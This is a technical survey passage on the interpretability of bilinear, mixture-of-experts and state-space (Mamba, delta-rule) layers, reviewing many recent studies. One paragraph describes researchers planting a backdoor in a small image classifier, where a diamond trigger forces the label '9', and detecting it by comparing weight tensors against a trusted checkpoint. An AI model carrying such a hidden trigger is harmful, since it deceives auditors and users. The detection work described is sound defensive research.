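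Riggs also replaced softmax attention with bilinear attention, which multiplies two sets of attention scores. Every layer then computes a polynomial, which removes another obstacle to exact analysis. The model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better, partly because bilinear attention had more parameters and less optimized software. Smaller versions did much worse, and nobody has measured how the gap changes at frontier scale.

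Polynomial layers can be combined and analyzed as a single polynomial. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) did this with three bilinear layers trained to classify photographs of house numbers. They could discard about 70% of the internal dimensions with no loss of accuracy. By their measure, the effective size of the second set of internal dimensions was 3.3 when they analyzed the layers together, compared with 166 when they analyzed them separately. Much of the apparent complexity of single layers did not affect the output. They describe the accuracy as equal to that of standard networks, though it was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points lower at every depth from one to four layers. The networks had no attention, and the degree of the polynomial doubles with each layer.

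Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues applied the same algebra to a backdoored model, a case that matters to auditors. They trained a one-layer bilinear classifier on house numbers, then continued training it to classify images with a small black diamond in the corner as "9". The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was 81%. They then scored several similarity measures by how sharply each separated checkpoints from before and after the change.

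| Measure | Separation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 | Test images |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 | Knowing the trigger |
| Cosine between raw weights | 0.15 | Weights |
| Similarity of symmetric tensors | 0.24 | Weights |
| The same, for the output "9" only | 0.43 | Weights |

Ordinary tests on clean images would almost certainly miss this backdoor, but the tensor comparison detects the change and locates the affected output without needing the trigger. It requires a trusted earlier version of the model and does not show what the trigger looks like. The largest language model in the study had two layers of bilinear attention, and the researchers acknowledge that their method excludes most state-of-the-art architectures.

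The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantive works on interpretability. One of them, TensorLens, rewrites a complete standard transformer as a single tensor, but this tensor depends on the input, so it can be used to answer behavioral questions.

### Is gating the obstacle?

With gating, a neuron can no longer be described simply as detecting one thing and writing another. But an ordinary MLP layer has no fixed interaction matrix either, because ReLU switches neurons on and off depending on the input. The elementwise nonlinearity, which models had long before gating, prevents an exact account of the layer.

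| MLP type | What does a neuron write when it fires? | Which pairs of input directions produce output $u$? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Its output vector | Depends on the input |
| SwiGLU | Its output vector or the opposite | Depends on the input |
| Bilinear | Ill-posed, since neurons are not unique | One fixed symmetric matrix |

By this comparison, SwiGLU is the least readable of the three because it combines the sign ambiguity of multiplication with the input dependence of an ordinary nonlinearity. One small change would turn it into the most readable, but developers have so far had little reason to make that change, since SwiGLU performs at least as well and has already had years of engineering work.

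An exact description may still be too complicated to understand. Riggs, who works on reverse engineering tensor transformers, reports in *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models* that the work is "STILL REALLY HARD" and that even a model the size of GPT-2 Small remains out of reach. Even if every weight-based question about such a model's layers has a well-defined answer, researchers would still have to find out which answers matter.

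## What do the weights determine in a mixture-of-experts model?

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with many, called experts, and adds a router that sends each token to a few of them. Each expert is usually a gated MLP, and its weights are as hard to interpret as any other gated MLP's. Routing makes interpretation harder because most of the weights an analyst reads are not used on any particular token.

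For example, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers, each with 32 experts. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its router selects four experts per token. The MLP layers hold 19.1 billion of the model's 20.9 billion parameters, but only 3.6 billion parameters in the whole model are used for a given token.

Let $x$ be the normalized residual stream at one token, $r_i$ the router's row of weights for expert $i$, and $E_i(x)$ that expert's output. The layer computes

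$$\ell_i=r_i\cdot x,\qquad T(x)=\text{the } k \text{ experts with the largest } \ell_i,$$

$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j\in T(x)}e^{\ell_j}},\qquad y=\sum_{i\in T(x)}p_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

The router computes a logit for each expert, keeps the top $k$, and converts their logits into shares that sum to one. The layer then multiplies each selected expert's output by its share and adds the results. Some models apply softmax to all the logits before selecting, so the selected shares sum to less than one.

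The router's rows and every expert's weights are fixed, but the selected set $T(x)$ and the shares $p_i(x)$ depend on the input. Unless the router also adds biases, normalization changes the shares but not the selected set, because it divides all the logits by the same positive number and so preserves their order.

### How many sets of experts are there?

Each router in gpt-oss-20b picks 4 of 32 experts, which allows $\binom{32}{4}=35{,}960$ different sets. Each layer is therefore an indexed family with up to 35,960 members, before counting the different shares. Across 24 layers, a single token has $35{,}960^{24}$ possible combinations, or about $2\times10^{109}$. Some may be unreachable, but any test set could cover only a negligible fraction of the rest.

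A layer that routes each token to 4 of its 32 experts can combine them in 35,960 ways. Each combination is a weighted sum of experts from the same set, so an analyst can read the 32 experts instead of every combination. But the analyst can't tell from the weights alone which experts will act together on a given text.

The weights determine some properties of a mixture-of-experts model regardless of what the router does. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, point out that each expert in Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 704 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 2,816 dimensions. The expert's output weights therefore confine what it writes to a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, whatever the input. But the model selects eight experts per token, and their subspaces could together cover the whole stream, so the layer may not be confined in the same way. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert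 has as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so even a single expert may have no such limit.

Knowing which expert ran is still useful. Bistras and Johnson trained small dictionaries of learned features to reconstruct expert outputs at one layer of the Gemma model. With one dictionary per expert, the dictionaries explained 52% of the variance, but this fell to 39% when the assignment of experts to dictionaries was scrambled for each text. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much of the gain comes from the subspaces alone, or whether people can interpret the features.

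### Paths that exist only when the router selects both ends

Suppose neuron $a$ belongs to expert $e$ in an early layer and has output vector $o_a$. Neuron $b$ belongs to expert $f$ in a later layer and has gate vector $g_b$. The virtual weight between them, $g_b\cdot o_a$, is a fixed number. Leaving out normalization, neuron $a$ directly contributes

$$[e\ \text{selected}]\;[f\ \text{selected}]\;\,p_e\,z_a\,(g_b\cdot o_a)$$

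to the gate reading of neuron $b$, where $z_a$ is the activation of neuron $a$ and each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. With a virtual weight of 0.5, an activation of 2 and a share of 0.3, the contribution is 0.3 if the router in each layer selects the relevant expert. Otherwise it is zero. If an attention head carries the signal to a later token, expert $e$ must run at the earlier token and expert $f$ at the later one.

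If gpt-oss-20b used its experts evenly, each would process 12.5% of tokens. Two experts in different layers would then share about 1.6% of tokens if routing in each layer were independent. Routing may be correlated across layers, so the true overlap for a pair could be anywhere from zero to 12.5%. The virtual weight between two experts that never process the same token is still well defined and can be large, but it doesn't describe what the model does at any single token.

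Direct paths involve only two experts, which keeps this problem manageable. The model has 276 pairs of layers and 1,024 pairs of experts for each, or 282,624 expert pairs in total. An auditor could run the model on a large body of text and record how often each pair occurs. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a similar correction from the Circuit Tracing work, which adjusts virtual weights to favor connections between features that are often active together. Both corrections use statistics from running the model, but a pair that never occurs in ordinary text might still occur on an input designed to trigger it.

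A selected expert may also have little influence on the output. In an appendix, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a preliminary look at a handful of attribution graphs, which trace how a model's components contribute to an output, for two Qwen mixture-of-experts models. The Gini index of expert influence within a layer averaged 0.92, on a scale from 0 (all experts have equal influence) to 1 (one expert has all the influence). An even split among the eight active experts would have given 0.62.

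### Reading the router's rows

A router row has as many entries as a residual stream vector, but it doesn't by itself describe which inputs the router sends to its expert. As with the unembedding, we can add the same vector $c$ to every row without changing the model's behavior. Each logit changes by $c\cdot x$, so the selected experts and their shares stay the same.

In the table, a router selects two of three experts. The first dimension of the stream stands for French text and the second for code. The shifted router adds $(-3,0)$ to every row.

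| Expert | Original row | Shifted row | Original logit for a French token, $(1,0)$ | Shifted logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(2,0)$ | $(-1,0)$ | 2 | -1 |
| B | $(0,2)$ | $(-3,2)$ | 0 | -3 |
| C | $(-1,-1)$ | $(-4,-1)$ | -1 | -4 |

Both routers select A and B, with shares of 88% and 12%, but A's row points directly toward French in the original and directly away in the shifted version. So the question "Does expert A look for French?" is ill-posed if it refers to A's row alone. We can reasonably ask whether French favors A over B, because the difference between their rows is $(2,-2)$ in both versions.

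Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that this shift preserves the model's function. They also show that if the router selects more than one expert, and the experts and router rows are sufficiently distinct, the only other change to the routing that preserves the function is renumbering the experts. Their proof assumes experts with ReLU activations and does not cover function-preserving changes inside each expert.

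Subtracting the average row from every row again removes the ambiguity. A centered row shows whether a feature raises an expert's logit relative to the average logit in the layer. But the router selects an expert when its logit exceeds the $k$-th largest logit among the other experts, and which expert ranks $k$-th changes with the input.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) uses this margin to find the features that matter to each expert in gpt-oss-20b. It estimates how much removing a feature would change the margin, and favors features whose effect is specific to tokens that reach the expert. In all five layers tested, the features chosen this way predicted routing better than those whose directions aligned best with the expert's row. The shift can change a feature's alignment with a single row but not the margin. However, the margin method also uses data from running the model,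 so the shift may not explain the difference.

The router does determine exactly which residual stream vectors reach an expert. If it selects only one expert, it selects expert $i$ wherever $(r_i-r_j)\cdot x>0$ for every other expert $j$. But which texts produce such vectors depends on all the earlier layers. Tran and colleagues note that an expert's behavior on inputs that never reach it does not affect the model. Two equivalent models could therefore contain experts that treat French text differently, as long as no French text reaches either expert.

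We can also read from the router what it ignores. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split the residual stream into a part that the router can read and a part at right angles to all its rows. With 32 experts and a 2,880-dimensional stream, the router in gpt-oss-20b can read at most 32 dimensions. Nothing in the other 2,848 can directly affect which experts it selects. (Adding a shared vector to every row can change one of the readable dimensions, so a split based on differences between rows would be slightly better defined.)

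This guarantee separates causes from correlations, which observation alone does not. Across six models, classifiers trained on the unreadable part still predicted the top expert in the same layer about 67% of the time, even though that part cannot influence the choice. The unreadable part also predicted the next layer's choice better than the readable part did, at roughly 65% to 75% against 35%. A feature that one router cannot read may therefore affect the next router's choice.

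### Do experts specialize in one subject?

Lasy and colleagues use the name Domain Specialization Hypothesis for the idea that each expert handles one subject, such as medicine or French. If that were true, an auditor could label each expert and largely ignore it when studying other subjects. They instead propose the Superposed Specialization Hypothesis, that an expert handles a collection of narrow, unrelated features.

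There are two reasons to expect unrelated features in the same expert. First, features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, training usually penalizes uneven use of experts. If each batch of training text covers only a few subjects, this penalty pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts.

To test the hypotheses, they took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average. The average would be 1 if each expert's features all concerned a single subject, and about 16.6 if features were assigned at random to clusters of equal size. The clusters probably weren't equal in size, which would lower the random figure, so experts may be less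 coherent than the gap suggests. One expert responded to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs".

Although routing doesn't follow subject boundaries, the features carry a lot of information about it. Lasy and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from these features whether the router would select each expert. In layer 12, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73, compared with 0.30 for predictions from the current token alone.

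### The case for reading whole experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Herbst, Wermter and Lee compared neurons in mixture-of-experts and dense models, using 12 models and 58 concepts such as parts of speech, programming languages and LaTeX elements. For each concept, they trained classifiers that used only $k$ neurons, with $k$ from 1 to 64. If one neuron is enough to identify a concept, the model has a neuron largely devoted to that concept, at least among the tokens tested.

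Expert neurons did better, and the advantage was largest with a single neuron. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts also tended to have cleaner neurons.

The design favors mixture-of-experts models in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, but from only 32 layers in the dense model. They also balanced the examples with and without the concept before selecting the tokens that reached each expert, so an expert's test set could still be unbalanced. If 90% of those tokens contained the concept, a classifier that always answered "yes" would score 0.95. The results are consistent with cleaner neurons, but part of the advantage may come from the router sending tokens with the same concept to the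 same expert.

Herbst and colleagues then treated whole experts as units. For each expert, a language model read the 20 passages in which it wrote most strongly to the residual stream and proposed a one-sentence label. A second model used the label to distinguish 10 passages that activated the expert from 10 that activated other experts. Most labels scored above 0.8. They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than covering broad subjects.

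As a further test, they wrote prompts from the labels of 30 OLMoE experts and measured each expert's direct contribution to a word it should promote. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer. But OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts, so an expert needs little more than to be selected to rank in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router skipped the labeled expert 80% of the time, less than the 87.5% expected by chance. The router did consistently select experts on prompts that matched their labels, which is the informative result.

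### Do the two findings conflict?

The findings about neurons and routing concern different objects and can both be true. An expert might process both spices and preprocessor directives, using a separate, clean neuron for each. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work on toy models. If unrelated features share an expert because they rarely interfere, we should expect its neurons to be clean.

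The disagreement over labels is real. Lasy and colleagues used their own test to evaluate the labeling method of Herbst and colleagues. The router had selected the expert in 15% of the test passages. The table gives F1 scores for predicting those passages from each explanation.

| Explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tokens that most often reach the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
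| Labels by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp explains each expert using 45 features, with examples of each feature both when the router selects the expert and when it doesn't. The two teams' scores are not directly comparable because the original test used passages that activated the expert most strongly, and always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. The original labels seem to describe an expert at its most active and miss much of what else it does. The labels for 19% of the OLMoE experts were so narrow that they scored zero in the new test.

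An auditor who wants to know everything an expert might do should distrust a one-sentence label. RouterInterp's longer explanations are better, but with a score of 0.49, they still leave many selections unexplained. Both methods require running the model, so neither shows that we can read an expert's role from its weights.

Ye and colleagues suggest reading the sequence of experts a token passes through instead. In gpt-oss-20b, they followed about 10 million tokens through nine middle layers and recorded the highest-ranked expert in each. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings, even across languages. For example, "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat) shared a path. Nine layers allow about 35 trillion such paths, so an analyst can describe only those that appear in the data.

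### Routers designed for inspection

A router could instead compare directions. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) give each expert an anchor vector $a_i$ and compute

$$\ell_i=\tau\,\frac{x\cdot a_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert a_i\rVert},$$

where $\tau$ is a learned constant. Adding the same vector to every anchor changes the angles, so it generally changes the model. The direction of a single anchor therefore has a definite meaning, unlike a single row of an ordinary router.

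Cosine routing performs almost as well as ordinary routing at small scale. In matched models with 256 experts per layer, perplexity was 12.57 with cosine routing and 12.45 with ordinary routing. The experts were about equally specialized under both by the study's measures, so cosine routing makes the router easier to inspect without giving the experts clearer roles.

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), Ternovtsii and Bilak shrink each expert to a single neuron, with one direction to read and one to write. Multiplying the output vectors by the unembedding matrix gave clear labels for about 15% of 8,192 experts, while around 65% were moderately mixed. One clearly labeled expert promotes "before", "after" and "earlier", and another promotes European capitals. This labeling step would work with any router, so much of the readability comes from the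 tiny experts rather than the cosine routing rule.

Interventions gave the labels some causal support. Shifting tokens toward the anchor of an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. Blocking one time expert lowered that probability by 34%. But blocking the experts labeled for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Even a correctly labeled expert affects the output only when it runs. The models had at most 84 million parameters, and Ternovtsii and Bilak do not claim that the results extend to large models with full-sized experts.

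Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, also uses single-neuron experts but removes their nonlinearity. Once the router has chosen its experts and their weights $p_i$, the layer is just a matrix,

$$\sum_{i\in T(x)}p_i\,o_i\,w_i^\top ,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that expert $i$ reads and $o_i$ the direction it writes. Schug selects eight experts at a time in each of several parallel groups, so each group's matrix has rank at most eight. With ordinary gated experts, the selected set and shares still leave a nonlinear function that depends on the input. Here they specify the computation completely.

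In models with 1.2 billion parameters, removing the nonlinearity even improved perplexity, from 20.6 with Swish to 18.2. An analyst still has to run the model to find out which matrix it uses for a given token, but can then read that matrix exactly.

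## What stays fixed in a state-space layer?

An attention head can look up any earlier token directly, but a state-space layer has only a fixed-size memory, its state, which it updates at every token. Information from an earlier token has to survive all the updates in between to reach a later one. Mamba is the best-known family of language models built from such layers, and linear-attention layers work in a similar way.

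### A layer with a fixed kernel

Older state-space layers apply the same update at every token. The layer splits its input into many channels, each with its own state. If $u_t$ is the number that enters one channel at position $t$, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output, then

$$h_t=A\,h_{t-1}+B\,u_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t .$$

$A$ determines what the state keeps, $B$ what the channel writes, and $C$ what it reads. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

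$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i} C A^{\,i-j}B\;u_j .$$

The effect of position $j$ on position $i$ is $CA^{\delta}B$, which depends only on the offset $\delta=i-j$. The channel's kernel is the list of these numbers, one per offset. If the state is a single number that keeps 90% of its value at each token, and $B$ and $C$ are 1, the kernel starts at 1, 0.90 and 0.81 and falls to about 0.35 after ten tokens. S4, an early state-space model, worked this way, as Rochau (2026) recounts in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*.

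The kernel is fixed and is the same in every equivalent version of the channel. An invertible matrix $P$ can change the coordinates of the state, turning $A$ into $PAP^{-1}$, $B$ into $PB$ and $C$ into $CP^{-1}$. The individual entries all change, but the factors of $P$ cancel in the kernel $CA^\delta B$. The kernel is even simpler than the rotary family of query-key matrices because it doesn't depend on what the tokens are. The weakness is that such a layer cannot retain a name for longer than it retains a comma.

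### Mamba's decay depends on the text

Mamba lets each token set its own update. The layer first projects the residual stream, mixes each position with the three before it through a short convolution, and applies the Swish function. Let $z_t$ be the result, and $u_t$ its entry for one channel. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, list the parameters that come next. Leaving out a direct term from the current input, the channel computes

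$$\Delta_t=\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,w\cdot z_t+b}\big),\qquad B_t=W_Bz_t,\qquad C_t=W_Cz_t,$$

$$h_t[m]=e^{-a_m\Delta_t}\,h_{t-1}[m]+\Delta_t\,B_t[m]\,u_t,\qquad y_t=\sum_m C_t[m]\,h_t[m],$$

where $m$ runs over the coordinates of the state. The step size $\Delta_t$ is always positive. A large step erases most of the old state and writes the current token strongly, while a small step does the reverse. The decay rates $a_m$ are fixed.

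To find the effect of position $j$ on position $i$, follow what the channel writes at $j$. Every later token multiplies it by another factor $e^{-a_m\Delta_k}$, and the exponents add up. With $\tau$ for the sum of the steps from $j+1$ to $i$, the effect of $u_j$ on $y_i$ is

$$\Delta_j\; z_i^\top\Big[\,W_C^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(e^{-a_m\tau}\big)\,W_B\Big]\,z_j .$$

The bracket resembles the rotary query-key matrix $W_{QK}(\delta)$, but it is indexed by elapsed time $\tau$ instead of the offset. With a decay rate of 1, if the next ten tokens each have a step of 0.1, then $\tau=1$ and about 37% of the memory remains. If nine have a step of 0.1 and one has a step of 5, then $\tau=5.9$ and about 0.3% remains. The offset is ten in both cases, so a list indexed by offset cannot represent both.

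The weights determine the bracket for every $\tau$, but not which $\tau$ applies to a given text. In the first layer, each step depends on only four tokens and can be calculated from the weights, but in later layers it depends on everything earlier layers added. Each channel also has its own elapsed time. Mamba-370m has 48 layers of 2,048 channels, so every pair of positions has 98,304 elapsed times.

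Elapsed time can change what a channel appears to match. If one state coordinate contributes 2 with a decay rate of 1 and another contributes -1 with a rate of 0.1, the total is 0.82 at $\tau=0.1$ and -0.17 at $\tau=1$. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) explains that Mamba-2 uses one decay rate for all the state coordinates in a head. The decay is then a single positive number multiplying $C_i\cdot B_j$, so the tokens in between can weaken a match but not reverse it. Mamba-3 adds a rotation, which allows intervening tokens to reverse a match again. Rotary embeddings turn by the same angle at every token, but the angle in Mamba-3 depends on the token, so an analyst would need to know the text to calculate the total rotation.

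### What the fixed parts can answer

| Fixed object | What it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rates $a_m$ | Which coordinates fade faster for the same steps | How many tokens a memory lasts |
| Step-size weights $w$ and bias $b$ | Which directions in $z_t$ make the channel overwrite its memory | Which texts produce those directions |
| Write and read weights $W_B$, $W_C$ | How well two vectors match at a chosen elapsed time | The elapsed time |
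| Convolution weights | How a channel mixes four neighboring positions | What information the channel carries |
| Output weights | The line along which a channel writes to the residual stream | The size and sign, since Mamba multiplies the output by a gate |

The bias sets a default step for tokens where $w\cdot z_t$ is zero. If that default is 0.01 and the decay rate is 1, a memory halves in about 69 tokens. This is only the channel's tendency, because a single large step can erase most of the memory.

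The weights can also give an upper limit on how much a coordinate remembers, whatever the text. Normalization limits the length of the vectors that enter the layer, so $w\cdot z_t+b$ has a lowest possible value. If that value were -7, every step would be at least 0.0009, and a coordinate with a decay rate of 1 could keep at most 40% of a memory over 1,000 tokens. If it were -12, the limit would be 99.4%, which rules out very little.

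Equivalent weights cause fewer problems here than in an unrotated attention head. Multiplying one row of $W_B$ by a constant and dividing the same row of $W_C$ by it leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the size of a write means little on its own. But unequal decay rates prevent most other changes of coordinates, much as unequal rotation speeds do for rotary planes. Mamba-2 uses a shared decay rate, which does not prevent them.

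Even asking how fast a coordinate's contents decay assumes that the coordinates stay fixed. Rochau proves that if the transitions are invertible, coordinates that change with the text can turn every decay factor into 1 without changing the outputs. The writes and reads may then depend on the entire preceding text. The dependence remains but moves elsewhere, as in the rewriting of rotary attention by Franco and colleagues.

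### The layer as an attention matrix

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) arranges the effects between positions in each channel as a matrix, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source. Multiplying the channel's inputs by this matrix gives its exact outputs before gating. Analysts can therefore use tools built for attention patterns, though they have far more matrices to examine. One vision model in the paper has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three heads.

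Ali and colleagues describe the matrix as a function of both the input and the parameters, so it is specific to one run of the model, as a transformer's attention pattern is. But the score behind each entry in a transformer's pattern depends only on two vectors, the offset between their positions, and fixed weights, whereas a Mamba entry also depends on the step size of every token in between.

The matrix can also fail to show which token matters most. In the earlier example, the token with a step of 5 erases nearly all of an older memory. Its own column shows only what it writes, and the erasure appears as a small number in the older token's column. Removing the erasing token would raise that number from 0.003 to about 0.4, but the recorded matrix does not show this. Treating a recorded normalization divisor as a constant causes the same kind of error.

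### A recall circuit specified in weights

Without decay, the product over intervening tokens disappears. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) uses this simplification to describe a complete circuit in terms of weights. It also removes the step sizes, gates, normalization and nonlinearities, which leaves a linear layer with a convolution in front.

The task is to read pairs such as "A 6 B 3 C 7" and answer "3" when B appears again. The convolution combines each token with the one before it, so when the model reads "3", it can store the value 3 under the key B. When B appears again, the model uses it to look up the value. Induction heads do something similar with two attention layers, but the convolution lets Mamba do it in one.

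If $\xi_j$ stacks the one-hot vectors of the previous and current tokens at position $j$, the simplified model computes

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i} G_{vv}\,\xi_j\;\big(\xi_j^\top G_{kq}\,\xi_i\big).$$

$G_{kq}$ acts as an expanded query-key matrix, and $G_{vv}$ as an expanded output-value matrix. Koren and colleagues predicted that $G_{kq}$ would match only the stored previous token with the current query, and that $G_{vv}$ would pass on only the stored current token. They tested these products because the individual matrices can differ between equivalent circuits. In a trained linear model, the entries that should have been zero were close to zero. The remaining blocks were more complicated than the identity matrices in the hand-built circuit.

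The theory also predicts how often recall succeeds. For one query, $N_f$ stored pairs, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, $D$ embedding dimensions and $N$ state dimensions, the probability is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f+N}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 pairs and 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 97% for $D=64$ and $N=16$, but only 32% if both dimensions are halved. Accuracy in trained linear models followed this curve closely.

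This weight-based answer is good, but it applies to a model that nobody deploys. Full Mamba models followed a similar curve once Koren and colleagues roughly halved one constant to fit the data. That suggests the same limit on memory, but the evidence is behavioral and does not show that the full model's weights contain this circuit.

### Circuits found by running Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied the pretrained Mamba-370m on sentences in which three friends go somewhere and two of them give something to the third. The model has to name the third friend, and does so about 96% of the time. When they replaced a layer's input at one position with its input from an altered sentence, layers 0 and 39 mattered most. They then blocked all layers from passing task-specific information between tokens and restored layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 15 and 39 were in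 every resulting set, while layer 0 was in only 18%.

They also found that the convolution in layer 39 shifts each name forward by one position. They could change which name the model gave by editing the layer's representations with averages from other sentences, which suggests that the layer stores names linearly. They do not know why the shift occurs. It may serve the same purpose as in the recall circuit of Koren and colleagues, where it puts a key next to its value, but nobody has shown that layer 39 works that way.

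Although the convolution has only four weights per channel, an analyst would have to know which channels carry names before reading the shift from those weights. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the shift by patching the convolution's contributions from each relative position.

Another approach is to look for parts of the model that restrict the flow of information. Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, identified layer 20 of Mamba-130M as a bottleneck. They used hidden attention matrices to help define directions in the layer's activations, and selected those that varied most across a large body of text. Multiplying the selected activations by 2 or 5 improved results by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. The gain suggests the intervention is useful, but the method selected 668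 of 768 directions in Mamba-130M, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that information passes through a small set of them.

### Two sets of heads for one effect

If the step size controls memory, an analyst might look for important heads by checking where the step is large. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) tested this on the state sink, the tendency of Mamba models to take large steps at boundary tokens such as the start-of-text marker and line breaks.

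One probe selected heads whose step-size activation rises at the start marker but not at other boundaries. A second probe ranked heads by activation and took the same number from the top. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, each probe selected 254 heads, and only 13 were in both sets. The table shows how much suppressing each set's output raised the loss in nats, compared with suppressing random sets of the same size.

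| Mamba-2 model and tokens scored | Start-marker set | Top-activation set | Start-marker set without shared heads | Top-activation set without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after the start marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | -1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | -1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, after the start marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | -0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

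Jiang and Zhang conclude that neither probe finds the only set of heads responsible. The evidence for two independent sets is weaker than their small overlap suggests. Without the shared heads, both sets still have a positive effect only in the last row. In the third row, the effect of the top-activation set comes almost entirely from the 13 shared heads. But in every row, at least one set still has an effect without the shared heads, so the overlap cannot fully explain the results.

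A measure computed from the weights did not determine which heads belong to the sink. Jiang and Zhang scored heads and channels by four measures, one of which uses only the stored decay rates, and compared the top 10% on each with the start-marker set. The overlap (the share of units in either set that are in both) was between 0.07 and 0.15. Chance would give about 0.05, and they had predicted more than 0.4. The decay-rate measure was among the best of the four on Mamba-2, so the low overlap is not specific to weight-based measures.

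Retrieval does depend on the selected heads. The 2.7B model retrieved a fact from a 1,024-token text in all 30 attempts normally, and in none with the start-marker set suppressed. Suppressing the same number of other heads, chosen for their large step-size activations, left retrieval intact.

### How much does the step size matter?

Jiang and Zhang also altered only the step sizes of the start-marker heads, leaving their outputs in place. This changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats in the two Mamba-2 models, compared with 1.5 to 7.3 nats when the outputs were suppressed. A rise of 0.16 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 15%, while a rise of 7.3 nats divides it by about 1,500.

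This result gives some support to weight-based analysis, because one of the interventions removed the token's influence on the step and kept the learned bias. Each head then had the same step at every token, so its decay depended only on the offset, as in an older state-space layer. For these heads and these tokens, a decay schedule computed from the weights would therefore be a good approximation, though the writes and reads would still depend on the text.

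*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested retrieval in two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by asking them to find a phone number in a long list. The prompt gave the name first, so the models did not have to remember every entry. They still often failed, but adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists.

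The researchers then copied the step sizes for about ten tokens of the phone number from the run with the extra word into the run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked list. Copying in the other direction removed the benefit. Enlarging the steps at those tokens made accuracy nearly perfect, so a constant step would be a poor approximation here.

The weights that compute the step size are easy to inspect because they form a single linear map from the layer's input. But Yarden and colleagues found that, without the extra word, an entry's relevance became clearly readable from the model's activations only after nearly ten layers. It appeared in the step sizes several layers later, often after the layers that mattered most for storing the number. The weights show which direction opens the memory, but the researchers had to run the model to find this delay.

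### Linear attention that erases selectively

Several recent models use a linear-attention layer that can replace one item in memory without weakening the rest. *STEPQuant* (2026) gives one equation for Gated DeltaNet, which the Qwen3.5 models use, and Kimi Delta Attention. The state is now a matrix $S_t$, with

$$S_t=(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)\,D_t\,S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top .$$

Here $k_t$ and $v_t$ are a key and a value computed from the current token, $D_t$ sets the general decay, and $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the layer writes. The layer looks up the value already stored under the key and moves that value toward the new one.

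The projections that produce keys, values and queries are fixed, and so are some parts of the decay. The decay formula in *SpectralShift* (2026) has the same form as Mamba's, with a stored rate and bias for each head and one term that depends on the token. But the effect of an earlier position on a later one contains a product of matrices, one for each token after the earlier position, up to the one that reads the memory.

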